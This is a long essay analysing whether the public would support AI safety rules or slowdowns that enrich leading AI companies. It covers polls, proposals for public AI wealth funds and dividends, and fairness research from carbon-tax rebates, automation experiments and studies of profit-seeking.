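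The most demanding test of this kind is the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,202 adults by researchers at the University of Maryland. Respondents considered a proposal to require any AI program used for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass tests first. They then read five arguments for the proposal and five against it, which experts from both sides had reviewed. Most respondents found the opposing arguments convincing. For example, 60% found it convincing that testing would hurt innovation and that companies would pass the cost on to consumers, and 69% found it convincing that federal bureaucrats would gain too much power. Yet 79% favoured the proposal, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. At least 39% of the sample must therefore have found the argument about innovation and costs convincing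 and still favoured the tests.

So people will support a safety rule that has drawbacks. It doesn't follow that they will support one that makes Dario Amodei richer, because being told a rule has drawbacks is different from being told who profits from it. In most of these questions, the burden falls first on the companies. The institute told voters that cybersecurity requirements "could burden AI companies with costly compliance requirements", and 70% supported them. Someone who dislikes AI companies would hardly object to that burden. The critics instead complain that it would help the leading companies by crushing the smaller ones, and none of the questions described here mentioned this.

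In the Maryland survey, profit came up as a reason to have the rule. The argument that AI corporations are "often reckless in their pursuit of profit" and cut corners on safety tests convinced 84% of respondents, including 86% of Republicans. The argument that companies must not be able to exploit AI for their own benefit convinced 82%. Some of the 79% who favoured testing may therefore have seen it as a way to restrain the companies. If Sacks persuaded those people that testing would raise the leaders' profits, they would lose one of their reasons for supporting it but keep the others.

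One result does hint that people would accept safety rules that also help AI companies. The argument about reckless corporations included a promise that testing would strengthen confidence in American AI products, which would presumably help the companies sell them, and 84% still found the argument convincing. But the promise took up only one short sentence, which didn't mention any individual or anyone's wealth. When the AI Policy Institute offered a policy whose stated aim was to help American companies develop AI quickly, only 19% chose it, against 69% for more safety review. Since the policy also meant no new review requirements, those voters may have been rejecting the danger rather than the help for companies.

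The polls described here cannot show how much support each measure would lose if the question named someone who would profit, but the margins show how large a loss each could withstand. If that information moved 20% of all respondents from support to opposition, required review would still lead by 45% to 42%, and Verasight's pause by 47% to 36%. Shared international standards, on which Amodei's third step depends, would trail by 35% to 46%. Slowing AI in general had only 38% support even before any such shift.

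## The view that the public will accept such a policy if it shares the gains

Those margins apply if the policy stays the same and only the news about it changes, but lawmakers could also change who gets the money. According to a third view, people object to an unequal division of the gains more than to profit itself, so a safety law that gave the public a share could still serve its purpose and keep majority support.

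Sharing the gains would help with only one of the two reactions that the pessimists expect. It would ease the resentment of voters who want a slowdown and object only to its making a billionaire richer, because they would get richer too. Voters who think the slowdown is a sham would still think so if they owned shares in Anthropic.

If the public's share is stock, nobody has to predict how much a policy will enrich anyone. If a slowdown raises Anthropic's value by a third, the public's stock also rises by a third. If the slowdown lowers the value, there is no gain to resent. Limiting executives' pay, as governments did in some bank rescues, would do much less here, because AI founders hold most of their wealth in stock.

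People who hold this view cite Alaska, which set up a fund in the 1970s to give its residents a share in oil profits. Oil companies still make money there, and each eligible resident got a $1,000 dividend in 2025.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that the inequality he expects from AI would justify higher taxes. He made a moral case for them, but he also appealed to billionaires' self-interest, warning that if they did not support a good version of such a tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob".

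### How the proposals would work

Bernie Sanders introduced the largest plan on 18 June 2026, separately from his bill to pause AI development. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on large AI companies. The tax would apply to any company that takes in at least $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest, so that the public would get half of the AI business only. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the two businesses could not share officers or directors.

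A commission of seven would manage the stock. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. One seat would go to an expert in AI safety, and others to people representing labour, privacy and public safety. Each year the fund would pay out 5% of its value, partly in cash to every American and partly for things like health care and housing.

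The commission would also vote its shares. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, quotes him as saying that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". With half the votes at every frontier company, the commission might be able to block a dangerous project at all of them at once. So his plan addresses procedural as well as distributive fairness. Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress but noted that the general idea had supporters in the industry.

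In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposes a public wealth fund. According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in AI companies and in the broader economy. OpenAI acknowledges in the paper that the gains from AI could end up with "a small number of firms like OpenAI". Under the plan that Fortune (2026) describes, companies would donate shares voluntarily, and citizens might receive the returns directly. Many details are undecided, including how much each company would give, and the paper calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

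In 2021 Altman made a more ambitious proposal, an American Equity Fund into which companies above a certain size would pay 2.5% of their market value every year. Adults would have received the proceeds in cash and stock (Diamant, 2026, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*).

The Trump administration has been discussing a version of the donation plan, which Altman first pitched to it in 2025, according to Quartz. The president named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take a stake (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). He said of the American people, "It would make 'em rich" (Hale, *'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026). By July the talks were about a 5% stake in OpenAI, with the hope that its rivals would give up a similar share.

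Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described these conversations as very preliminary. One idea was to put the shares into Trump accounts, tax-favoured investment accounts for children. Nobody had settled whether the government would get voting rights or board seats, and it would probably need permission from Congress to hold the shares.

Alex Bores, the New York politician, proposed an "AI dividend" that would begin only if AI put large numbers of people out of work. He compared it to fire insurance. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* lists three sources of money:

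- a "token tax", which is a modest tax on the use of AI (tokens are the chunks of text that models process)
- public stakes in frontier AI companies
- changes to the tax code that make it less attractive to invest in AI that replaces workers

Bores set no amount for the payments. His plan would also spend some of the money on retraining and some on government oversight of AI safety, which OpenAI's plan would not fund directly. AI companies would probably pass part of the token tax on to customers, who would then be funding part of their own dividend.

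*AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict, combines a dividend with a slowdown. The American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and a "Citizen's Dividend" helps make the average person about 200 times richer during the 2030s, according to a footnote that one reader quoted. If people believed that figure, they would hardly care what Altman earned. But the money depends on an economic boom that has not happened, and voters would have to accept the slowdown first.

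In his 2025 paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that companies develop the most powerful AI under government rules and let investors all over the world, including the public, buy their shares. He also wants to reduce the risk that a government seizes the shares, and argues that owners are more likely to cooperate with a system that lets them keep what they have.

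The complaint against Bostrom's model is that it rewards reckless owners. The founders and early investors who pushed ahead with a dangerous technology would keep their stakes, and could sell some of them at a high price to the people they had endangered. The model may still be the easiest to put into practice, since it takes nothing away from the people whose cooperation it needs. But if people mainly object to an unequal division, it should also be among the least popular, because it widens ownership only among people who can afford shares.

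### What a household would receive

The Next Web (2026) calculated that a 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $42.6 billion, based on the company's $852 billion valuation at its March funding round. James O'Donnell divided this among roughly 133 million American households in *Your family's $300 stake in OpenAI* (2026), published in MIT Technology Review's newsletter The Algorithm, and got about $320 each.

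That is a one-time payment of $320 in stock. A fund that instead kept the stock and paid out 5% of its value each year, as Sanders's would, could send each household $16 a year. The next table applies the same arithmetic to larger stakes, using Anthropic's value after its first day of trading and the $7 trillion that Sanders expects his fund to hold.

| Public stake | Value of the stake | Stock per household | Payment per household per year, at 5% |
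|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $320 | $16 |
| 5% of Anthropic | $87.5 billion | $660 | $33 |
| 5% of both | $130 billion | $980 | $49 |
| 50% of all large AI companies | $7 trillion | $52,600 | $2,630 |

Sanders's office puts the last figure at more than $1,000 per person, which is right if the fund spends its whole payout on cheques and nothing on housing or health care. OpenAI would have to be worth about $53 trillion, 62 times its March valuation, for a 5% stake in it to pay each household $1,000 a year.

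So the objection that the payments are too small to matter is correct, at least for now, about the plan that the companies favour. O'Donnell thought these plans functioned "more as a story than a policy", and suspected that their real purpose was to convince Americans that the boom would be big enough to share. OpenAI's fund might grow, and would grow fastest if AI succeeded as spectacularly as Altman expects, but a voter deciding about a slowdown today would be considering only a promise of larger payments later.

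Suppose a safety policy raised Anthropic's value by 10%, or $175 billion. With a 5% public stake, each of about 340 million Americans would gain roughly $26 in stock, and each of the seven founders would gain $1.9 billion before any donations. With a 50% stake, each American would gain about $257 and each founder $1 billion. The public as a whole would gain about two thirds as much as the founders combined in the first case, and over twelve times as much in the second. A voter who compares his own gain with Amodei's may still find either division absurd.

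### Whether a public stake would weaken safety rules

A government that owns shares in AI companies loses money when it regulates them strictly. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) raise this objection in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, although they share the senator's aims. They expect such a government to remove regulations, suppress competition and promote AI whether or not it suits the purpose. They cite Norway, whose wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. In their view, this has not made the companies greener, and the country's dependence on them has held back its climate policy.

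Critics from other political camps agree. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes, points out that the government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and may prosecute them. He thinks it cannot do these things neutrally if it owns part of the companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren fears that a government with shares would be lenient on safety and then rescue the companies if they failed. Axios gave the example that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in its own decision on whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

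Voters might develop the same interest. Suppose Sanders's fund is paying everyone $1,030 a year, and a proposed pause would cut AI share prices by 30%. The pause would cost each person about $310 a year, or over $1,200 for a family of four, and opponents would certainly use this as an argument against it. Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". Taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but people would still see their dividends fall.

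With the 5% stake in OpenAI, the same fall in prices would cost a household about $5 a year, which is not enough to turn anyone against a pause. So it is hard for both objections to apply in full to the same plan. Payments too small to win people over are also too small to corrupt them, while payments large enough to overcome resentment would give people a reason to oppose any rule that lowered profits. (Officials in charge of a $42.6 billion stake might be tempted in either case.)

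Taxes have a milder version of the same problem. Sanders and Schneier would prefer to tax data centres' energy use or AI tokens, but a slowdown might reduce that revenue too. Governments collect large sums from cigarette taxes and still restrict smoking, so an interest in an industry's success does not always prevent regulation. The effect probably depends on how directly the public feels the loss, and a falling dividend is more visible than falling tax revenue.

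The design of a fund could reduce the conflict of interest that comes from owning AI stock. OpenAI's proposed fund would also invest outside AI, so an AI slowdown would hurt it less. Sanders's bill bars the fund from bailing out AI companies and tells the commissioners to promote public safety, but it also tells them to promote "financial solvency", and these goals may conflict in the cases that matter. Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, objects that the current proposals all leave the stock with the government. Giving the stock directly to citizens would remove officials' conflict of interest, but voters would still have one.

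Some people also see public ownership as good for democracy. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that government stakes have "civic dividends" that critics overlook. Their argument applies better to Sanders's plan, which includes votes and board seats, than to a donation that might include neither.

A second worry is that the companies would be sharing the gains in exchange for government protection. Sanders and Schneier argue that AI billionaires are open to such an extraordinary measure because they expect to get back more in favourable policy than they give up in stock. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. O'Donnell noted that staying on the administration's good side was pretty essential for AI companies.

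A small gift of stock would cost the owners little. If OpenAI gave away 5% of its stock and friendlier treatment then raised its value by 5.3%, the owners would have lost nothing. Under Sanders's plan, its value would have to double for them to break even. Once critics explained this bargain, a small voluntary gift could therefore make the policy seem to enrich executives more, and people who already suspected regulatory capture would have a new example. A large compulsory transfer is much less open to this criticism, which is presumably one reason the companies have not asked for it.

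### What polls show about sharing the gains

In Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026), 72% of the American public said AI benefits shareholders, and only 32% said it benefits workers.

The same survey, from April 2026, asked 1,000 adults, 105 corporate leaders and 102 institutional investors for their top three priorities for distributing AI profits. Among the public, 63% chose spending on workers, such as higher wages and training, and 57% chose lower prices for customers. Corporate leaders preferred research and development (72%) and returns to shareholders (54%), though the share of them choosing lower prices had risen from 29% to 40% since January. Investors were closer to the public than corporate leaders were in their support for spending on workers, which 67% of investors chose.

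These executives came from business in general, so their answers are only a rough guide to what Altman or Amodei would choose. Members of the public seem to want better pay and lower prices, both of which a slowdown might delay. Their answers suggest that a wealth fund is not the only way to share the gains and may not be the most popular.

Payments are also popular when a pollster asks about them. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* found that 65% of respondents, including 75% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans, thought everyone should get a direct financial benefit. Almost every group's first choice was cash from a tax on AI profits, but the youngest respondents leaned towards public ownership, retraining and investment in AI safety.

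Support is even higher for Sanders's plan. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults, conducted in the second half of June, about a law requiring AI companies to transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund. When the question did not name Sanders, 69% were in favour, including 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. Among a randomly chosen part of the sample told that the proposal was his, support was 64%. That five-point difference is close to what chance could produce in a sample of this size, but the drop among Republicans, from 59% to 48%, is more likely to be real. Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* reports that the share of all respondents who supported the plan "strongly" was three points higher when he was named.

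The survey question mentioned none of the usual counterarguments. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, lists several, including that the plan violates property rights and would discourage investment. DeHaven adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, answers that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public has a claim to the wealth. Nobody knows how many of the 69% would still agree after hearing both sides. Schena (2026) thought setting up such a fund would require many hard choices, and a single survey question can hardly cover them.

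Fewer people backed the idea when they had to pick it from a list. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), also from June, asked 1,000 adults to tick every policy they would urge lawmakers to adopt. A dividend from taxing AI companies and data centres was the most popular of the seven options, but only 40% ticked it. Free retraining got 37%, and removing tax breaks for data centres got 36%. People tick fewer policies on a list than they would approve if asked about each one, so this doesn't contradict the 69%, but it suggests that many supporters of sharing do not feel strongly about it.

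A larger problem for this view is that Sanders's plan would make AI executives poorer. Anthropic's founders would lose half of a holding worth about $140 billion. Some of the 69% may want a dividend, while others may want to take something away from companies they distrust. In that sample, 43% thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were primarily designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were genuine attempts to protect the public. People who would take half of Altman's stock might not accept a law that made him richer, even if it also paid them $16 a year.

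None of these polls combined a safety rule, a gain for executives and a share for the public, as this view does. A survey experiment could test this combination with three groups. The first would read about a slowdown, the second would also learn that the slowdown would raise the leading companies' value, and the third would learn both this and that the public would own part of the companies. If support were 60% in the first group, 48% in the second and 56% in the third, sharing would have restored two thirds of the lost support. The experiment should also vary the size of the share, since 5% and 50% are very different offers. Researchers have already run similar experiments on carbon taxes, where the government can return the money to the public as a rebate.

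## How far perceived fairness changes support for a policy

The three views disagree first about how much perceived fairness affects support. The pessimists expect a policy that looks unfair to lose most of its support, even among people who think it would protect them. The optimists expect it to lose only a little. The case for sharing the gains assumes that fairness matters a lot and that money can restore a policy's perceived fairness.

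Researchers have studied how perceived fairness affects support most thoroughly in climate policy, especially with carbon taxes, which raise the price of petrol, heating and other things that cause carbon emissions. They have studied technology companies less, and none of the studies described here tested a law that makes AI executives richer.

### What the climate studies found

A 2022 meta-analysis pooled 89 datasets from 51 articles, covering 119,465 participants in 33 countries, to compare 15 possible reasons why people support or oppose climate taxes and laws. Perceived fairness correlated most strongly with support, at 0.65.

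A correlation of 0 means two answers are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means each can be predicted perfectly from the other. Squaring the correlation shows that 42% of the differences in support go along with differences in perceived fairness. Trust has a correlation of 0.23 with support, so its share is only 5%.

With a correlation of 0.65, about 73% of the people who think a policy is fairer than the typical person does would also support it more than the typical person does. If fairness had nothing to do with support, half of them would. The table gives the equivalent percentage for some of the other reasons. These figures assume that people's answers follow a bell curve.

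| Reason | Correlation with support | Of those above the midpoint on this reason, share also above it on support |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is fair | 0.65 | 73% |
| The policy will work | 0.54 | 68% |
| Concern about climate change | 0.48 | 66% |
| Belief that people are changing the climate | 0.23 | 57% |
| Trust in institutions and politicians | 0.23 | 57% |
| Higher income | 0.04 | 51% |

So fairness mattered more than belief in the problem, and much more than trust. North America was an exception, with a correlation of 0.61 for belief, compared with 0.17 in Europe. For Americans, believing in the problem may matter about as much as thinking the policy is fair.

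The meta-analysis also found that support for a policy had a correlation of 0.73 with how fairly people thought it treated different groups, but 0.17 with whether they thought it was fair "for me". A voter might therefore object to a policy that enriches Amodei even if it costs the voter nothing. A payment to each voter would raise support mainly by making the whole division look fairer.

### Why the correlation may exaggerate

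Suppose a man opposes a carbon tax because the party he votes against proposed it. When a pollster asks him about the tax, he says that it is unfair, that it won't work and that it costs too much. His opinion about fairness did not cause his opposition, but enough people like him would produce a strong correlation between the two.

The meta-analysis cannot show how many people call a policy fair just because they like it. It excluded experiments that varied the policy, and it used simple correlations, with no adjustment for party or anything else. One pattern in the results suggests that such people are fairly common. Perceived fairness correlated more strongly with support for regulations such as bans (0.78) than for taxes and other economic policies (0.57), and so did the belief that a policy will work (0.73 against 0.49). Fairness and effectiveness are quite different qualities, so when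 both correlate this strongly with support, many people are probably just expressing how much they like the policy.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. A Republican who turned against a slowdown because Trump did might tell a pollster that it was a giveaway to Anthropic. He would still oppose it after seeing proof that Anthropic would gain nothing.

### Experiments with carbon taxes

Survey experiments avoid the problem of party loyalty, and many of those on climate policy concern carbon tax rebates. Canada introduced such rebates in 2019, when the federal government imposed a carbon tax on several provinces and returned the revenue to households, 80% of which received more than they paid. Researchers surveyed the same Canadians five times between February 2019 and May 2020. Between the first and last surveys, support for carbon pricing changed by no more than two percentage points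 in Ontario and rose by five points in Saskatchewan, to 32%.

Many people had not noticed the money, but showing them their rebate did not change their support for the tax. Just after the rebates went out, only 55% of people in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan knew that they had received one. The researchers showed a randomly chosen half of their respondents in the two provinces a mock-up of their own tax return, with the true rebate prominently displayed. These respondents became less likely to think that the rebate covered what the tax cost them, though for most households it did. That reaction was concentrated among supporters of the Conservative Party, which opposed the tax.

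The Swiss results were slightly better. Switzerland pays its rebate as a discount on health insurance, which in 2019 came to 5.35 francs a month for every resident. In a survey of 1,050 people, 85% did not know about the discount, even though the policy was more than ten years old. The researchers asked a random half of them to find their insurance forms and look for the discount. Support for the existing tax rose by 0.19 points on a four-point scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is enough to move someone from the middle of the range to above 58% of people. Support for a higher tax did not rise.

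The 2035 Initiative's *Rebate schemes haven't fixed the politics of carbon pricing*, a policy brief based on this research, concludes that returning the revenue has so far not increased support in either country. That is discouraging for people who want to win over voters with a share of AI profits. The discount that most Swiss people had not noticed was worth about 64 francs a year to each person, while a 5% public stake in OpenAI might pay a household $16.

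These experiments told people about their own gains, which are only one part of fairness. A Swedish experiment, *The impact of compensatory measures on public support for carbon taxation* (2020), measured perceived fairness directly. People thought a larger tax increase was less fair than a smaller one and supported it less. However, a change that makes a policy seem fairer on average can still lose some people's support. Adding compensation made the tax seem fairer, but it raised support only among people on the right and lowered it among people on the left. Some left-wing Swedes may have wanted the government to spend the money on something else.

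Identical experiments in the United States, Canada and Germany also had limited results. Jagers reports in *Bridging the ideological gap* that the effects of returning the revenue were mostly modest, varied between countries and appeared only in some ideological groups. Where they appeared, perceived fairness was a crucial link between the rebate and support for the tax. This is better evidence that fairness affects support than the meta-analysis, because the researchers changed the policy themselves. But they did not directly control how fair people thought the tax was, so someone who came to like it because of the money might then have started calling it fair.

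People also disagree about what a fair division is. *Supporting carbon taxes* describes a choice experiment with 6,000 German heads of household. When the only options were direct payments, they preferred an equal sum for everyone to payments for the poorest or for those the tax hit hardest. Their choices depended partly on their finances and on their different ideas of fairness. If Americans felt the same way about AI, they would prefer an equal dividend to Anthropic's suggestion of paying particular groups, such as displaced workers.

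### A company's decision to automate

The closest experiment to the question of whether corporate profit is fair is *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024), which is about replacing workers with machines. It surveyed about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. All of them read about a manufacturer introducing a new technology to cut production costs. One group read only about the harm, in a short news item where an employee predicted up to 150 job losses. Another group read that some jobs would go, others would appear, and prices might fall.

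On a five-point scale, the group that read only about the harm rated the fairness of the company's decision 3.23 on average, and the group that also read about benefits rated it 3.68. Judging by the sampling error, that gap is about half a standard deviation, which is a lot for a few sentences. A third group saw tables with exact figures for jobs, wages and prices, and rated it 3.37.

The numbers in these tables varied at random, which let the researchers see that the product's price mattered most. When the new technology halved the price, the average fairness rating was 3.52, compared with 3.19 when the price stayed the same. Cuts in workers' pay lowered the rating, but increases did not raise it. The company saved money in every version, so people apparently minded its savings less when customers got some of them. This supports the idea of sharing the gains, although cheaper products may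 be the best way to share them.

The researchers then asked about eight government policies, including retraining, a basic income and a tax on automation. Support for these policies was practically the same in all three groups, even though the text had changed people's opinion of the company.

This is some evidence against the pessimists, but it is indirect because their prediction is about a policy that is itself unfair. The policies here were remedies for job losses, and a person can think a company behaved fairly and still want retraining for the people it dismissed. Magistro and colleagues also cite a British experiment by Jeffrey (2021), in which politicized rhetoric about automation made people more likely to think the resulting inequality would be unfair, which in turn raised their support for redistribution. A campaign against a slowdown would presumably resemble Jeffrey's text more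 than a table of prices.

The prospect of financial incentives also improved workers' opinions of automation in an experiment reported in *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), which surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries. The prospect of more say over how the technology was used had no significant effect. Distributive fairness seems to have counted for more than procedural fairness here. But the workers were judging machines in a workplace, and voters may care more about having a say over a law.

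### Which AI systems people want to ban

*Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (Heinrich and Witko, 2025) reports an experiment on support for AI regulation itself. Some participants read news about how technology would affect jobs, in some cases jobs like their own. On average, their support for regulating AI changed only modestly, but people who knew more about technology reacted strongly. If a threat to people's own jobs has so little effect on most of them, news about the share price of somebody else's company may have even less, except among people who follow the industry closely.

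*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) used a conjoint experiment to compare economic and moral objections. In 2019, 932 people in Germany, Britain, Chile, China and India were each given five pairs of AI systems and chose which system in each pair the government should ban. The systems differed in seven ways, such as whether they put people like the respondent at risk of unemployment and whether they collected data without consent. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature changed the chance that people chose to ban a system.

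| Feature of the AI system | Germany | Britain | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7 |
| Takes data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3 | +9 | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4 | +2 |

(The Indian figure for unemployment is for a "somewhat high" risk. The Chilean figure for data and the Chinese and Indian figures for discrimination are small enough to be chance.)

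Economic effects and moral objections both mattered, and in Germany the moral objections mattered more. Ehret also calculated how people would respond to a system with every moral fault but the best economic effects, meaning new jobs and little unemployment. People in Germany were still more likely than average to ban it, and people were not clearly less likely to ban it in any of the five countries.

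If people thought that enriching an AI billionaire was wrong in the same way as discrimination, a dividend might not make up for it either. But the faults tested in the experiment were all harms that the AI system did to people, not profits. The samples were also small, averaging fewer than 200 people per country, and left out the United States. The experiment does give a sense of scale, since a feature that people found clearly objectionable usually changed their choices by 7 to 22 points.

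### Distrust of companies and support for regulation

The largest of these studies is a conjoint experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* in July 2026. A survey company ran it in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

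A proposal that aimed at safety was 12 points more likely to be people's choice than one that aimed at innovation. This was about four times the effect of either of the other features. People preferred governments to technology firms by only about 3 points overall, though Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese all had that preference. On these figures, a safety rule that technology firms had written would beat a government's plan for innovation by about 9 points. (About 39% of respondents failed a rather demanding attention check, but leaving them out made little difference.)

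That result supports the optimists, since most people seem to care more about what a rule is for than about who wrote it. But the proposals didn't mention that the firms might profit. Some respondents may have thought of that when they read "technology firms", and others probably didn't.

Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked all participants how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average answer was 5.28 on a seven-point scale, and 5.40 in the United States. People who saw AI as risky agreed more strongly, as did people who knew more about AI. Support for regulation was not significantly associated with political ideology, trust in technology firms or trust in government.

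This result counts against the pessimists' prediction that distrust of the companies will spread to the rules, because a strong effect would very likely have shown up in a sample this large. It also gives little support to the opposing idea, that distrust makes people want more regulation. Both effects could exist and cancel out if some people who distrust the firms want them under control, as Karpf does, while others suspect that any regulation will serve the firms, as Sacks does. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to it in advance. The question was about regulation in general, and a person who distrusts Anthropic can agree that AI requires regulation and still reject a rule that Anthropic asked for.

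Distrust did affect who people wanted to do the regulating. People with little trust in technology firms preferred government more strongly, though even those with a lot of trust slightly preferred it. *Sustainability challenges of artificial intelligence and Citizens' regulatory preferences* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2023), a German survey study, found that people who distrusted technology companies were less willing to rely on voluntary measures but did not demand binding laws more than others did. In both studies, distrust mainly made people less willing to let the companies regulate themselves.

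### From carbon taxes to safety rules

A carbon tax visibly raises people's heating bills, while its benefits are decades away. Drivers who think the tax is unfair are also reminded of it whenever they buy petrol. Most AI safety rules are less visible to the public because the company pays for the tests. If it passes on the cost, a subscription might go up by a dollar without customers knowing why. Voters who think a testing rule is unfair will therefore probably object less strongly, unless a politician keeps repeating the objection.

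Carbon taxes also raise a different kind of unfairness, since arguments about them are mostly about who pays and whether the poor pay too much. People may apply another standard when the objection is that AI executives profit.

The climate evidence should therefore apply best to policies that spend public money, such as subsidies or paying a company to close. Taxpayers would bear the cost, and the payment to shareholders would be easy to see. The evidence applies less well to required testing. A slowdown is somewhere in between, because people might miss out on a better medicine or a cheaper product without knowing it.

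Given these limits, any estimate for safety rules is rough. Suppose that news about executives' profits makes a rule seem half a standard deviation less fair, about as much as the wording changed opinions of the manufacturer in the experiment by Magistro and colleagues. Suppose also that fairness and support for AI rules correlate at 0.78, as the meta-analysis found for climate regulations. Support then falls by about 0.4 standard deviations if the whole correlation is causal, and by about 0.2 if only half of it is. The smaller drop is as large as the rise that the Swiss researchers got by sending people to find their insurance forms. The table applies both figures to polls from earlier sections.

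| Policy and poll | Support now | If half the correlation is causal | If all of it is causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause until rules exist (Verasight) | 67% | 60% | 52% |
| Required safety review (AI Policy Institute) | 65% | 58% | 50% |
| Companies should slow down or stop (CBS News) | 55% | 47% | 40% |
| Slowing the overall pace of AI (Short and Casper) | 38% | 31% | 24% |

On this estimate, at least half the public would still support a required review or a temporary pause even in the worse case, but the narrow majority in the CBS poll would disappear in both cases. Support would fall less if some people never heard the news, and more if a campaign made the rule seem more unfair than a few sentences in a survey can. It would barely fall if people did not think it unfair for a company to profit from a rule that protects them.

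## Whether people object to a company's gain in itself

A company's profit often comes with something else that people dislike, such as a higher price or a lost job. A hypothetical law that slows AI development without harming the public would separate the two. Under this law, AI subscriptions stay at the same price, taxes do not rise, and nobody minds that new models arrive later. Anthropic's shares go up by 10% because its rivals can no longer catch up. The question is whether voters would support this law less than an otherwise identical one that did not raise the share price.

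People may resent a company's profit because they feel the company is taking advantage of them, because they take the profit as a sign that it is doing harm, or simply because they dislike getting less than somebody else. They would be objecting to the gain itself only in the last case.

### When people call a profit unfair

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler surveyed randomly chosen residents of Toronto and Vancouver by telephone in 1984 and 1985 about small business decisions (*Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, 1986). Roughly 100 to 200 people heard each story about a decision, and nobody heard two versions of the same story. In one, a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. Of the people who heard it, 82% called this unfair.

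Respondents accepted some price rises. When a grocer had to pay 30 cents more for each lettuce and charged customers 30 cents more, 79% found it acceptable. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people think customers are entitled to the price they are used to, and companies to the profit they are used to. In this view, a company may raise prices to protect its usual profit but may not increase its profit by making its customers worse off.

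The story closest to the imaginary slowdown is about a factory that sells tables for $200. In one version, the cost of making a table falls by $20 and the factory keeps its price the same. In another, the cost falls by $40 and the factory cuts its price by $20. The factory makes an extra $20 per table either way, but 53% of respondents found it acceptable to keep the whole saving, while 79% found it acceptable to keep half and pass the rest on to customers.

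So 47% objected to a gain that left customers no worse off. Some may have thought that the factory owed its customers part of the saving, and so that the gain did come at their expense. The difference between the two versions also supports the idea of sharing the gains, because people objected less to the same profit when customers got something too. Each version had only about 100 people, so the true difference could be anywhere from 13 to 39 points.

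Another pair of questions changed who got the money but not how much the customer paid. In both, a store that has been out of Cabbage Patch dolls for a month finds one a week before Christmas and auctions it. In the first version, 74% of respondents called this unfair, but only 21% did when told that the proceeds would go to UNICEF. The giving pledge by Anthropic's founders might reduce resentment in the same way, though probably by less, since it is revocable and covers only part of their stock.

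People especially objected to companies that took advantage of a lack of competition. When a grocery chain charged 5% more in a town where it had no competitors, 76% called it unfair, and answers were similar at 10% and 15%. Nearly everyone condemned a store that raised its prices while its only competitor had to close temporarily, and 68% said they would go to a drugstore five minutes further away to avoid one that did this.

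A slowdown that held back Anthropic's competitors would put it in a similar position to that drugstore. People would probably be angry if it then raised its prices, but if it kept them the same, it would look more like the table factory, and opinion might divide about evenly. The public may therefore care more about the prices the leading companies charge during a slowdown than about what happens to their shares. Kahneman and colleagues also remarked, without testing it in the survey, that people admire and envy someone who doubles his money on securities in a month, and do not accuse him of gouging. AI founders get rich in much the same way.

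People's judgments also depended on whether the company was making money. In an area where jobs were scarce, 77% of respondents called a 5% pay cut unfair when the company was making money, but only 32% did when it was losing money. This suggests people would object less to a payment that only covered an AI company's losses from closing a laboratory than to one that included a profit.

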